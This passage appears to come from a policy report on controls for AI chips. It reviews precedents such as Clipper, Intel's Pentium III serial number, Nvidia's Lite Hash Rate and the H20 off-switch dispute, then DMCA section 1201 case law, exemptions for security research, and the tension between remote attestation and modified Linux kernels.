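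The flaw Blaze found let users escape Clipper's control, which made the chip less useful to the police but did not expose honest users' calls to thieves. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's 2025 statement against off-switches, blurs this difference by citing flaws in Clipper as a lesson about back doors that hostile outsiders can exploit. Clipper's central store of keys did create that danger, but a regulator of AI chips would worry most about users escaping the control.

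By 1996 Clipper had effectively failed. The Department of Justice was the only significant buyer of telephones that used it, and the administration had turned to other plans for obtaining keys. Blaze's paper cannot have caused most of this failure, because the public had turned against the chip before he published it.

Sales were poor for reasons other than distrust, too. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, and both people on a call needed one. Few private customers wanted encrypted telephones of any kind. People who wanted encryption on their computers could get free software without escrow. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a product whose keys the US government held.

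### The Pentium III serial number

On 20 January 1999, Intel announced a less intrusive plan to give each of its forthcoming Pentium III processors a unique 96-bit number that software could read. Intel thought online shops could use the number as an extra check on a customer's identity, and companies could use it to keep track of their PCs.

Privacy groups saw that companies could also use the number in a processor to track people. If many companies recorded it, they could combine their records and follow one person's activity across the internet. Websites can recognise a returning visitor with a cookie, a small file that the visitor can delete, but nobody could delete the processor's number.

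On 25 January the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups called for a boycott, with the slogan "Big Brother Inside", a play on Intel's advertising. Intel had planned to ship the processor with the number readable, but it partly gave way the same day and said it would supply software to turn the feature off by default. Several PC makers also disabled it in their machines' firmware.

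This compromise did not last. In February the German computer magazine *c't* reported that a program could turn the number back on without the owner's knowledge. Privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and in November a technology panel of the European Parliament asked members to consider keeping such chips out of Europeans' computers. In April 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have a serial number. It later removed the feature from the last versions of the Pentium III.

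The number could also be faked. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out in 1999 that a shop could not read the processor directly. It had to rely on software on the customer's PC to report the number, and a dishonest customer could change that software. The feature would therefore have identified honest people more reliably than fraudsters. A TPM's signed reports avoid this weakness.

Making the number impossible to fake would have strengthened the privacy complaint, because the number could then have been used to track people more reliably. To resolve the complaint, Intel would have had to change who could read the number and give owners an off-switch that other people's software could not reverse.

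The boycott had no visible effect on sales. Intel's revenue rose by about 12% in 1999, to a record $29.4 billion. That total covers all its products, and some customers may have joined the boycott, but most people who needed a fast PC evidently bought one. Intel gave up the serial number because it brought bad publicity and the threat of regulation while earning the company little.

Intel later put a similar number, called the Protected Processor Inventory Number, in its Xeon server processors. Only highly privileged software can read it, and the server's operator can lock it. It has attracted very little opposition. A company that owns thousands of servers benefits from being able to identify a faulty processor, and the number is not used to track private individuals across the internet. AI chips also run in data centers, so this case may be a better guide than the earlier one to how their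 buyers would react to an identifier alone.

### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned money by running huge numbers of hash calculations on their cards. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that miners and speculators bought about a quarter of the cards shipped in the first three months of that year.

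Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining is the closest precedent for a usage limit on AI chips, because it slowed one kind of work and left the processor fast at everything else. The company announced on 18 February 2021 that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software that lets a PC use it, slowed the card when it detected signs of the mining calculation. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

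| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia mistakenly releases a test driver that removes it |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to more cards and labels them "Lite Hash Rate" |
| August 2021 | Mining software recovers about 70% of full speed |
| February 2022 | Thieves steal Nvidia's data and demand an end to the limit |
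| May 2022 | Mining software restores full speed |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |
| October 2022 | A new driver removes the limit |

The limit lasted less than three weeks. Nvidia withdrew the faulty driver, but people had already copied it and could keep using it on the cards they had. Nvidia could fix only new RTX 3060s, which it made incompatible with the old driver. Although Nvidia had designed the chip, the firmware and the driver, an ordinary mistake in releasing software defeated the limit. A regulator would need to protect the process for approving updates as carefully as the chip.

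In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed the mining limit, and later also demanded that the company make its drivers open source. Nvidia did not publicly give in. The group released some of the data, including two certificates Nvidia had used to sign software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals used the certificates to disguise malware.

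The theft is a warning for any AI chip control that depends on a manufacturer's secrets, because the mining limit gave criminals something to demand. The stolen certificates, however, were not the keys to that limit. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, including the one on Nvidia.

#### Did gamers get the cards?

There is little public evidence that the limit changed who bought the cards. Nvidia said that more than 80% of the current-generation gaming cards it shipped in the quarter to July 2021 had the limit, but this figure doesn't show who bought them. Nvidia repeatedly told investors that it had little ability to measure how much of the demand came from miners.

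The limit probably had a modest effect, because a rise in the currency's price could offset it. For example, a $600 card that earned $6 a day from mining and used $1 of electricity a day would pay for itself in 120 days. If the limit halved its earnings, that would take 300 days, which would put off many miners. If the currency then doubled in value, the limited card would again pay for itself in 120 days. The price of Ethereum's currency did more than double in the eleven weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale.

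Retail prices are only weak evidence that the limit worked. In Germany, Nvidia's cards sold for about three times their list price in May 2021 and about one and a half times in early July, soon after Nvidia extended the limit to more models. But the cryptocurrency lost about half its value in the same weeks, and China cracked down on mining. Prices of AMD's cards, which had no such limit, also fell.

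Nvidia also sold separate processors for miners, hoping to draw them away from gaming cards. Sales fell from $266 million in the quarter to July 2021 to $24 million in the quarter to January 2022, although mining remained profitable for much of that time. Miners could still buy AMD's cards, older Nvidia cards or limited cards whose mining speed they could partly restore. The shortage eased in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Ethereum then stopped using mining, which removed the reason for the limit.

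Consent was a much smaller problem. Nvidia announced the limit before the sale, labelled the cards and did not slow cards that people already owned. Gamers lost nothing they cared about and hoped to benefit. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose by 61% in the year to January 2022. Cards were so scarce that buyers had little choice, but there was no sign of a backlash like the one against Intel.

A limit on AI work would be harder to confine to forbidden uses. Nvidia had to recognise one well-known calculation, but training a forbidden model uses much of the same arithmetic as running a permitted one. The limit would also restrict the chip's main customers, so a regulator could not count on a larger group of buyers who did not mind it.

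### The H20 and the alleged off-switch

Nvidia designed the H20 as a less powerful AI chip that it could lawfully sell in China. The United States blocked those sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

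The regulator based the accusation on what Americans had said. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator said US experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, which Congress was then considering in the Chip Security Act. It did not describe a test in which anyone had found such a feature in an H20. The technology could be mature without being in that chip, and the bill had not become law.

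Nvidia denied the accusation at once, and in August published a longer statement saying that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. It compared a hardwired off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted optional monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled. The statement did not mention Lite Hash Rate, which showed that Nvidia would limit customers' use of a chip when it had a commercial reason, although that limit was public and was not a remote off-switch.

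Pressure on Chinese buyers grew in August. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster called the chips unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Officials also sent companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, but did not ban it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In the notices, officials asked why companies preferred the chip to Chinese ones and whether they had found any security problems.

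#### What happened to sales

Nvidia's sales to China collapsed, but the dates make it difficult to blame the accusation alone:

| Quarter to | Reported sales | Main restrictions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20: $4.6 billion | US block began in April |
| July 2025 | H20: none to China | US block until July |
| October 2025 | H20: about $50 million | Chinese pressure on buyers |
| July 2026 | H200 to China: less than $0.9 billion | US licences and Chinese import limits |
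| October 2026 | H200 family to China: $2.4 billion | US licences and Chinese import limits |

The summons came after the July 2025 quarter ended, so it cannot explain that quarter's lack of sales. Fortune (2025) reports that a few Chinese customers had received American licences by then, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from them. The October quarter, which followed the summons, is more informative. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. She did not give separate figures for the two causes.

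Besides their security motive, Chinese officials wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and had urged them to do so the year before the summons. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using uncertainty to reserve enough of the market for Huawei's output while letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs.

Later restrictions fit that explanation. In September 2025 the regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Global Trade Alert (2025) also lists a reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres that November, and a December rule that chipmakers use 50% domestic equipment. Fear of an American off-switch could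 explain the data centre ban, but it does not explain the equipment quota well.

The security worry may still be sincere. China has also restricted Tesla cars and iPhones in some sensitive places, and any government would be cautious about running military or police systems on a rival's hardware. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach studied Chinese commentary on whether to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Security was one of four objections they found, alongside dependence on American decisions, harm to domestic chip companies and reliance on Nvidia's software. The American block on the H20 in April 2025 gave strong support to the objection about dependence, because it had cut off supply without a switch inside the chip.

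#### The H200 in 2026

The United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Beijing then told customs officials not to admit the chip, as heise online reported in *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. Nvidia made the first deliveries under the new licences months later, and they accounted for less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

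Chinese companies still wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card.

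The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain because the estimate comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's licensed sales to China over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. For 600,000 chips, that is at most about $5,500 each, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sales, or may have sold some to intermediaries elsewhere. The high prices on the mainland are better evidence of demand than the stockpile estimate.

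On 17 November 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Do buyers reject chips that report on them?

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that built-in tracking could damage trust in American chips and send customers to foreign suppliers. It cites Clipper and the H20 as parallels, and says that Clipper caused American companies commercial losses, but gives no figures. Its other examples are Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly over US control of its software. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced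 those decisions.

Clipper is the best evidence for the claim, because customers were free to refuse it and nearly all did. The other cases support a narrower conclusion. Most PC buyers accepted the Pentium III, and Chinese companies were paying three times the old price for H200 servers a year after their own regulator had accused Nvidia of hiding an off-switch. A company may well buy a chip it distrusts if the value of the work done in the meantime outweighs the risk of losing the chip.

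Lite Hash Rate worked on the card and sent no information to outsiders about what the owner was doing, so it provides no evidence about reporting. The H20 provides only weak evidence, because nobody has shown that it had the alleged features. The episode does show that a US proposal can damage trust in chips already on the market. An actual requirement would give the Chinese government a stronger argument and make denials like Nvidia's much harder to maintain.

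Governments and manufacturers were often less tolerant of these features than the people buying the chips. Intel withdrew its serial number while the processor was selling well, and Beijing held back chips that China's largest companies wanted. American officials therefore cannot judge whether other countries will accept such controls by asking data-centre operators alone. An operator in Malaysia may gladly accept location checks in return for faster approval, as one of its suppliers suggested, but the Malaysian government may object to an off-switch that Washington controls.

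Whether people accept a control also depends on what it does. An identifier that helps owners manage their servers is much easier to accept than a control that lets a foreign government stop those servers. Intel's experience suggests that promises about default settings do little to reassure people if someone else's software can change those settings. Publishing the design, as Petrie and colleagues recommend for flexHEG, would not reassure a government that objected to the chip's declared functions.

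Nvidia's plan to make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies may provide a better test. In 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional and under the customer's control, but the new requirement means it would no longer be optional for these companies. The tool has a real reporting feature and these customers can choose another supplier, so their orders after the requirement takes effect would be more direct evidence of how buyers respond than any of these four cases.

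## How did courts and legislators treat circumvention?

In the United States, the main anti-circumvention law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in October 1998. It forbids people to bypass a technical protection or trade in tools for doing so, and the protection's maker can sue those who do. Film studios and game publishers have often won cases under it. Makers of garage-door openers and printers sued rivals under it and lost, because judges doubted that the locks on these products had much to do with copyright. A lock on an AI chip would raise the same doubt.

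### What section 1201 forbids

The first ban covers the act of circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Read literally, the ban applies even to someone who owns a DVD and decrypts it only to watch it on an unsupported computer.

The ban on tools covers making, importing and selling them. It applies to any product that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. Congress banned tools that defeat copy controls as well as those that defeat access controls. It did not ban the act of defeating a copy control, because ordinary copyright law already deals with unlawful copying.

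A successful plaintiff can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or tool, without proving loss. Someone who sold 1,000 copies of a cheat could therefore owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. People who break the law deliberately and for profit also risk up to five years in prison for a first offence.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt groups of users from the ban on circumvention if the ban prevents them from doing something lawful. The exemptions don't lift the ban on circumvention tools, so a company that sells a farmer a tool to bypass a tractor's software lock may still break the law, even if the farmer may bypass the lock to repair the tractor. Exemptions also expire. The Librarian let one for unlocking new mobile phones lapse in January 2013, and Congress passed a law in 2014 to bring it back.

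The European Union's Copyright Directive of 2001 requires member states to provide similar protection against circumvention and the trade in tools for it. A separate directive on computer programs covers only the commercial trade in tools whose sole intended purpose is to get past a program's protection.

### Code as speech

In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the DVD decryption program DeCSS on its website. Eight film studios sued, and a federal judge in New York ordered the site to remove the program and stop knowingly linking to other copies. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* on 28 November 2001.

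The judges accepted that computer code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. But they held that section 1201 regulates what code makes a computer do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Congress therefore needed only a substantial reason for the ban, not the compelling one it would need to ban an opinion, and the judges found that preventing piracy met that standard. Corley did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the ruling still binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

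The same reasoning would probably support a congressional ban on programs that disable controls on AI chips. It would give much weaker support to a ban on articles that describe a chip's flaws in general terms.

### Must the lock protect a copyright?

Almost every modern product contains some copyrighted software. If that were enough to invoke section 1201, a manufacturer could add a short program to any product and sue rivals who made compatible parts.

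Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink, which sold a universal remote control that worked with them, arguing that the remote bypassed a lock on the opener's software. On 31 August 2004 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. It held that a seller is liable only if the access its tool provides is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects, and homeowners who opened their own garage doors did not infringe copyright.

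Eight weeks later the Sixth Circuit ruled against the printer maker Lexmark for a different reason. Lexmark's printers ran a check that rejected some refilled toner cartridges, and Static Control sold a chip that let the cartridges pass. Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the program that ran the printer. The judges pointed out that anyone who bought a printer could read that program from its memory, so the check blocked use of the printer but not access to the copyrighted program.

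The Ninth Circuit took a broader view on 14 December 2010, in a case about anti-cheat. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the online game World of Warcraft for its users. The game's publisher, Blizzard, used an anti-cheat system called Warden to find such programs and disconnect the players who ran them, and MDY altered Glider to avoid detection. The court declined to follow *Chamberlain* and held that Congress had created a separate right against circumventing access controls, which a copyright owner can enforce even if nobody infringes the copyright.

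Even on this view, the lock has to control access to a copyrighted work. Warden controlled access to the live game world, which players could experience only while connected to Blizzard's server, so MDY lost on that point. Warden did not control access to the game's code, because players had it on their own disks.

The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement. The Ninth Circuit's reading could matter most for AI chips, because that court covers California, where Nvidia and AMD are headquartered.

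### Lawsuits against cheat sellers

Cheat sellers are hard to bring to trial. *Destiny developer obtains first of its kind jury verdict against hackers* (2024), a commentary by the law firm MBHB, says that none of the earlier cheat lawsuits its lawyers had reviewed reached trial, because the cheat makers were anonymous or the dispute went to private arbitration.

In *Bungie v. AimJunkies*, the maker of the online shooter Destiny 2 sued a cheat seller in 2021. In May 2024 a Seattle jury found the defendants liable for copyright infringement and awarded Bungie the $63,210 they had made in profit. AimJunkies had argued that it never accessed or modified the game's code. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *AimJunkies denied new trial against Bungie*, the judge replied that Bungie only had to show that the cheat copied protected aspects of the game, and could do so with circumstantial evidence.

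An arbitrator, rather than that jury, decided Bungie's own section 1201 claims. The arbitrator's award of about $4.4 million was some 70 times the jury's, largely because the DMCA's fixed damages don't depend on the seller's profits. Perkins Coie (2023), Bungie's law firm, announced that a judge had confirmed the award and a permanent injunction that June. The only circumvention claim at the trial came from a defendant, James May, who accused Bungie of bypassing protections itself, according to an order in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Bungie Inc v. Aimjunkies.com et al*. The jury rejected May's claim.

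The defendants dropped their last appeal in 2025, so the verdict and the award stand. TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reports that the shop's website was offline by then. It also quotes an email, supposedly from AimJunkies, admitting circumvention, but TorrentFreak could not confirm who sent it.

Sony had less success in Europe. It sued Datel, whose products gave players of a PlayStation Portable racing game options that Sony had not made available at that stage of the game. Datel's software changed only values that the game stored temporarily in the console's memory, not the game's code. Sony partly won in Hamburg in 2012 but lost on appeal in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *Sony Loses as CJEU Rules Datel’s RAM Data ‘Cheat’ Non-Copyright Infringing*.

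On 17 October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the directive on computer programs does not protect such values unless someone could use them to reproduce the program (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/23*, 2024). Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling on 31 July 2025 and conclusively rejected Sony's claim.

The ruling is narrow. On the same day, the German court sent a case about ad-blocking software back to a lower court because that software might alter code and not just temporary values. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* adds that cheat makers often have to reverse-engineer a game, which can give publishers another claim. Lober, in *Why the European Court of Justice's decision on cheats*, also expects little change for online games, whose operators have other grounds for suing. Sony's case concerned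 altering a program, not bypassing a lock, so it left the EU's anti-circumvention rules unchanged.

### The burden on research

Section 1201 worried security researchers soon after it took effect. In September 2000 a music industry group challenged the public to defeat its new methods of marking recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues defeated most of them and gave up the prize money so that they could publish. In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned them by letter that publication could expose them to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference.

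Felten's team sued for the right to publish. The industry then said it had never meant to sue them, and the team presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed the case in November because there was no longer a dispute to decide, so it produced no ruling that would protect later researchers.

The authorities went further against Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer at ElcomSoft. He had worked on a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. The FBI arrested him in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he gave a talk on e-book security at a hacker conference. Adobe, which had complained to the FBI, withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, but Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. On 17 December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, apparently because jurors doubted that the company,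 whose program was legal in Russia, had meant to break American law.

The prosecution was for selling a tool, not for giving the talk, but a foreign researcher could still reasonably conclude that it was safer to stay away.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the hardware engineer Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 in 2016. Green wanted to publish a book on his security research. Huang wanted to sell a device to let people save and edit video protected by HDCP, the encryption between players and screens. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented them, argued that the law stopped people from making lawful use of copyrighted works and publishing what they learned.

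The plaintiffs lost twice on appeal. In December 2022 the court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ*. By then the government had conceded that Green's book would not break the law. On 2 August 2024, in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected the claims that section 1201 is unconstitutional on its face and that the exemption process amounts to censorship in advance. The Association of American Publishers, which supported the government, highlights the court's comparison of the ban on circumvention with an ordinary ban on trespass. Researchers can still argue that the law is unconstitutional in a particular case.

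### Sony BMG's hidden software

Copy protection can itself be a security threat, and the public then depends on researchers willing to examine it. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows PCs. On 31 October the security expert Mark Russinovich reported that one of the company's two systems, XCP, hid itself from the PC's owner as a rootkit does. Other programs could also use XCP to hide, and within two weeks criminals had released malware that did so.

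Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. In mid-November the company recalled the XCP discs. Customers had bought about 2 million of them. Researchers then found a separate flaw in the other system, MediaMax, which was on many more discs.

Customers sued, and a 2006 settlement offered them replacement discs, free downloads and, in some cases, small cash payments. That December, Sony BMG agreed to pay about $5.75 million to California, Texas and some 40 other states. In January 2007 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The company had to disclose restrictions before customers bought a disc, get their consent before installing software, and pay up to $150 to anyone whose computer it had damaged.

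The authorities objected that Sony BMG had installed copy protection secretly and made it hard to remove, which harmed people who had paid for their music. They did not object to copy protection itself. A chip maker that hid a location check from its customers could face similar claims, but these would be much harder to bring if the government required the check and the maker disclosed it.

Customers could have learned sooner that Sony BMG's XCP discs were dangerous. Alex Halderman, a graduate student who worked with Felten at Princeton, had already found security problems with the discs, but he delayed publishing for several weeks while he asked lawyers about the DMCA. In November 2006, a year after Sony BMG recalled the discs, the Librarian of Congress created a DMCA exemption for people who test or repair CD copy protection that endangers a computer.

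### Which lawsuits removed a tool?

Courts have stopped several sellers, but other people often keep the tool in circulation:

| Tool | Legal result | What the seller did | What happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS, for DVDs | Injunction upheld in 2001 | *2600* removed the program | Copies stayed online |
| Glider, for World of Warcraft | Injunction in 2009 | Stopped selling | Players turned to other bots |
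| AimJunkies' cheats | $4.4 million award in 2023, jury verdict in 2024 | Website offline by 2025 | Off sale at that shop |
| EngineOwning's cheats for Call of Duty | $14.5 million judgment in 2024, with no defence offered | Stayed online after the judgment | Remained on sale |
| Yuzu, which runs Nintendo Switch games on PCs | $2.4 million settlement in 2024 | Stopped development | Others adapted its public code |

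Suing the seller works best when users need the seller's continuing help. A cheat has to be updated whenever the game's defences change, so it soon stops working for subscribers if the seller shuts down. DeCSS, which decrypted DVDs, needed no updates because the studios could not change the encryption on discs that people already owned.

Legal action also works only against defendants whom the courts can reach. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who helped sell devices for running pirated games on the Switch and other consoles, was arrested in the Dominican Republic and, in February 2022, sentenced to 40 months in prison in the United States. EngineOwning, based largely in Germany, could ignore an American judgment. Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 faces a similar obstacle because the cracker is anonymous.

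A lawsuit or prosecution could disrupt a business that sells smugglers a way to bypass an AI chip's controls and keeps that bypass working. It could do little about a published method that exploits a flaw that can't be fixed, and nothing about a foreign intelligence agency that develops a method for its own use.

### What law would protect a chip control?

None of these cases concerned a control on an AI chip, so how they would apply to one is a matter of inference.

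Export law is the most obvious legal support for a location check, because it punishes the diversion that the check is meant to reveal. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The rules also cover goods moved between foreign countries, so they can apply to a smuggler who sends chips from Malaysia to China, although arresting that person may be difficult.

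If a data centre in Malaysia switched off the location check but kept every chip where its licence allowed, the operator would probably break export law only if a regulation or the licence itself required a working check. The Commerce Department could add such a condition. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required licence holders to report credible signs of tampering, which is weaker than a ban on tampering.

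Section 1201 already bans both the act and the tools, but it may not fit. Neither a location check nor a usage limit guards a film, a game or any other work that somebody might copy. A chip maker would have to argue that the lock controls access to the chip's own copyrighted firmware, and its chances would depend on which court heard the case:

| Ruling | What the chip maker would have to show | Likely result |
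|---|---|---|
| *Chamberlain* | That the bypass gives access related to copyright infringement | The maker loses if the owner only wants to run the chip |
| *Lexmark* | That the lock blocks access to the firmware, not just use of the chip | The maker loses if owners can already read the firmware |
| *MDY* | That the lock controls access to the firmware, even if nobody infringes | The maker might win if the firmware stays encrypted until the lock allows access |

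Even the Ninth Circuit's approach would thus protect some designs and not others, for reasons unrelated to national security. European law has a similar limit. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that the Copyright Directive protects only measures meant to prevent acts that need the copyright owner's permission. American copyright law also has little force abroad. Prosecutors could charge ElcomSoft because it sold its program to Americans over the internet, but the law probably would not cover a tool made and used only in China.

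Congress could ban tampering directly instead of relying on copyright law. The Clean Air Act already forbids people to disable a vehicle's emissions controls and forbids companies to sell parts whose main effect is to bypass them. It applies to machines that people own, as a chip law would. But it has not ended the practice. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners had removed emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. Officials could inspect those trucks on American roads much more easily than they could inspect chips in a data centre abroad.

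### Protection for people who test the chips

A government that relied on chip controls would want independent researchers to find the flaws before smugglers did. Section 1201 has permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but they are narrow. Security testers, for example, need permission from the computer's owner or operator and must comply with other laws.

Since 2015, the Librarian of Congress has granted a wider temporary exemption for good-faith security research. It covers programs on a device that the researcher acquired lawfully, or whose owner agrees to the test, if the researcher takes care to avoid harming the public. A university that bought an AI chip and examined its firmware would probably qualify. A team that rented the chip from a cloud company would need that company's consent. The exemption doesn't protect researchers from claims under other laws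 or contracts, and it doesn't cover distributing a tool they built for the test.

Researchers have less to fear from section 1201 of the DMCA if it does not apply to chip controls. A new ban on tampering would put them at legal risk unless Congress included an exception for research. The Librarian's exemption would not protect them from the new ban, because it lifts only the ban in section 1201.

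People who study AI models have found a gap in these protections and asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing models for bias and other harmful behaviour. Senator Mark Warner supported protecting such work, according to the Augusta Free Press' *Researchers, Sen. Warner encourage inclusion of AI in national digital copyright legislation*. The Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

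The U.S. Copyright Office explained the refusal in its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024). It concluded that the researchers' main difficulties came from AI companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts, which an exemption could not change. It also thought that many common methods of testing models do not involve circumvention. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, who took this to mean that researchers acting in good faith could use those methods without fear.

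That reading is a little optimistic, because an AI company can still close a researcher's account or sue under another law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing protections generally cover research into security flaws but may not cover research into bias. This gap should matter less for tests of a chip's controls, which more closely resemble traditional security research.

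The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption is among those it plans to keep (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

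The exemption for repairing medical devices is the exception. Device makers and entertainment companies opposed its renewal, so its supporters must now argue for it again in the full proceeding. Eight weeks earlier, Gayed notes, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the device makers' lawsuit against the same exemption. If chip makers disliked what security researchers found, they could oppose the security research exemption in the same way in a later round.

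Public comments on the disputed and new proposals are due between December 2026 and March 2027. The deadline for proposing a new exemption passed on 24 August 2026, so researchers who want one specifically for AI chips will probably have to wait for the round that takes effect in 2030. Until then, they would have to rely on the general exemption to test any mechanism the Chip Security Act introduced.

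## What happened to users of open-source software?

Open-source licences let anyone read a program's code, change it and share the result, and users often want to run versions they have changed. Much of the software on AI clusters is open source, including Linux, the operating system on nearly all of them. Remote attestation, however, works by approving known software. A service that requires it will refuse a newly changed version, even if the change was lawful and useful.

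Linux users have faced this conflict for more than twenty years. They have nearly always kept the right to change their software, but a machine running the changed version has often lost access to a service or to part of its own hardware.

### Why a repair and a cheat look alike

Suppose two Linux users change the kernel, the core of the operating system. One fixes a bug in the driver for her wireless card. The other makes the kernel give false answers to anti-cheat software. When they start their PCs, each TPM records a hash of the new kernel, and neither hash matches that of the published version. The game's server can't use these hashes to distinguish the bug fix from the cheat, because a hash doesn't show what a change does or why someone made it.

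The server could approve more versions, but there are too many to approve them all. Anyone who compiles the Linux kernel chooses among thousands of options. Just 20 yes-or-no choices allow more than a million (2²⁰) different kernels, even if nobody changes the code.

Publishers can approve signing keys instead, and accept any kernel signed by an organisation they trust. Epic Games takes this approach because a custom kernel can easily return false data to anti-cheat. The user with the wireless card could sign her repaired kernel with her own key, but that would prove only that the PC's owner approved the change, which would not help a server trying to catch dishonest owners.

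Publishing the change would not solve the problem either, because somebody would still have to read it, judge it harmless and confirm that the running program came from the published code. The maintainers of a Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux) can do this for a few official kernels, but hardly anyone would do it for a change one person made for their wireless card.

### The objections of 2002

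Critics predicted the conflict in 2002, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning "trusted computing" for PCs. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" in his essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*. He argued that companies, rather than owners, would control PCs, and warned that people might be unable to run free operating systems at all.

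Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, made a more specific prediction in a widely read FAQ. A company could have its own version of Linux certified and publish the code, as the licence required. Anyone could still change the code, but trusted services would reject the changed version because it would have no certificate. The company would comply with the licence but remove much of its practical value.

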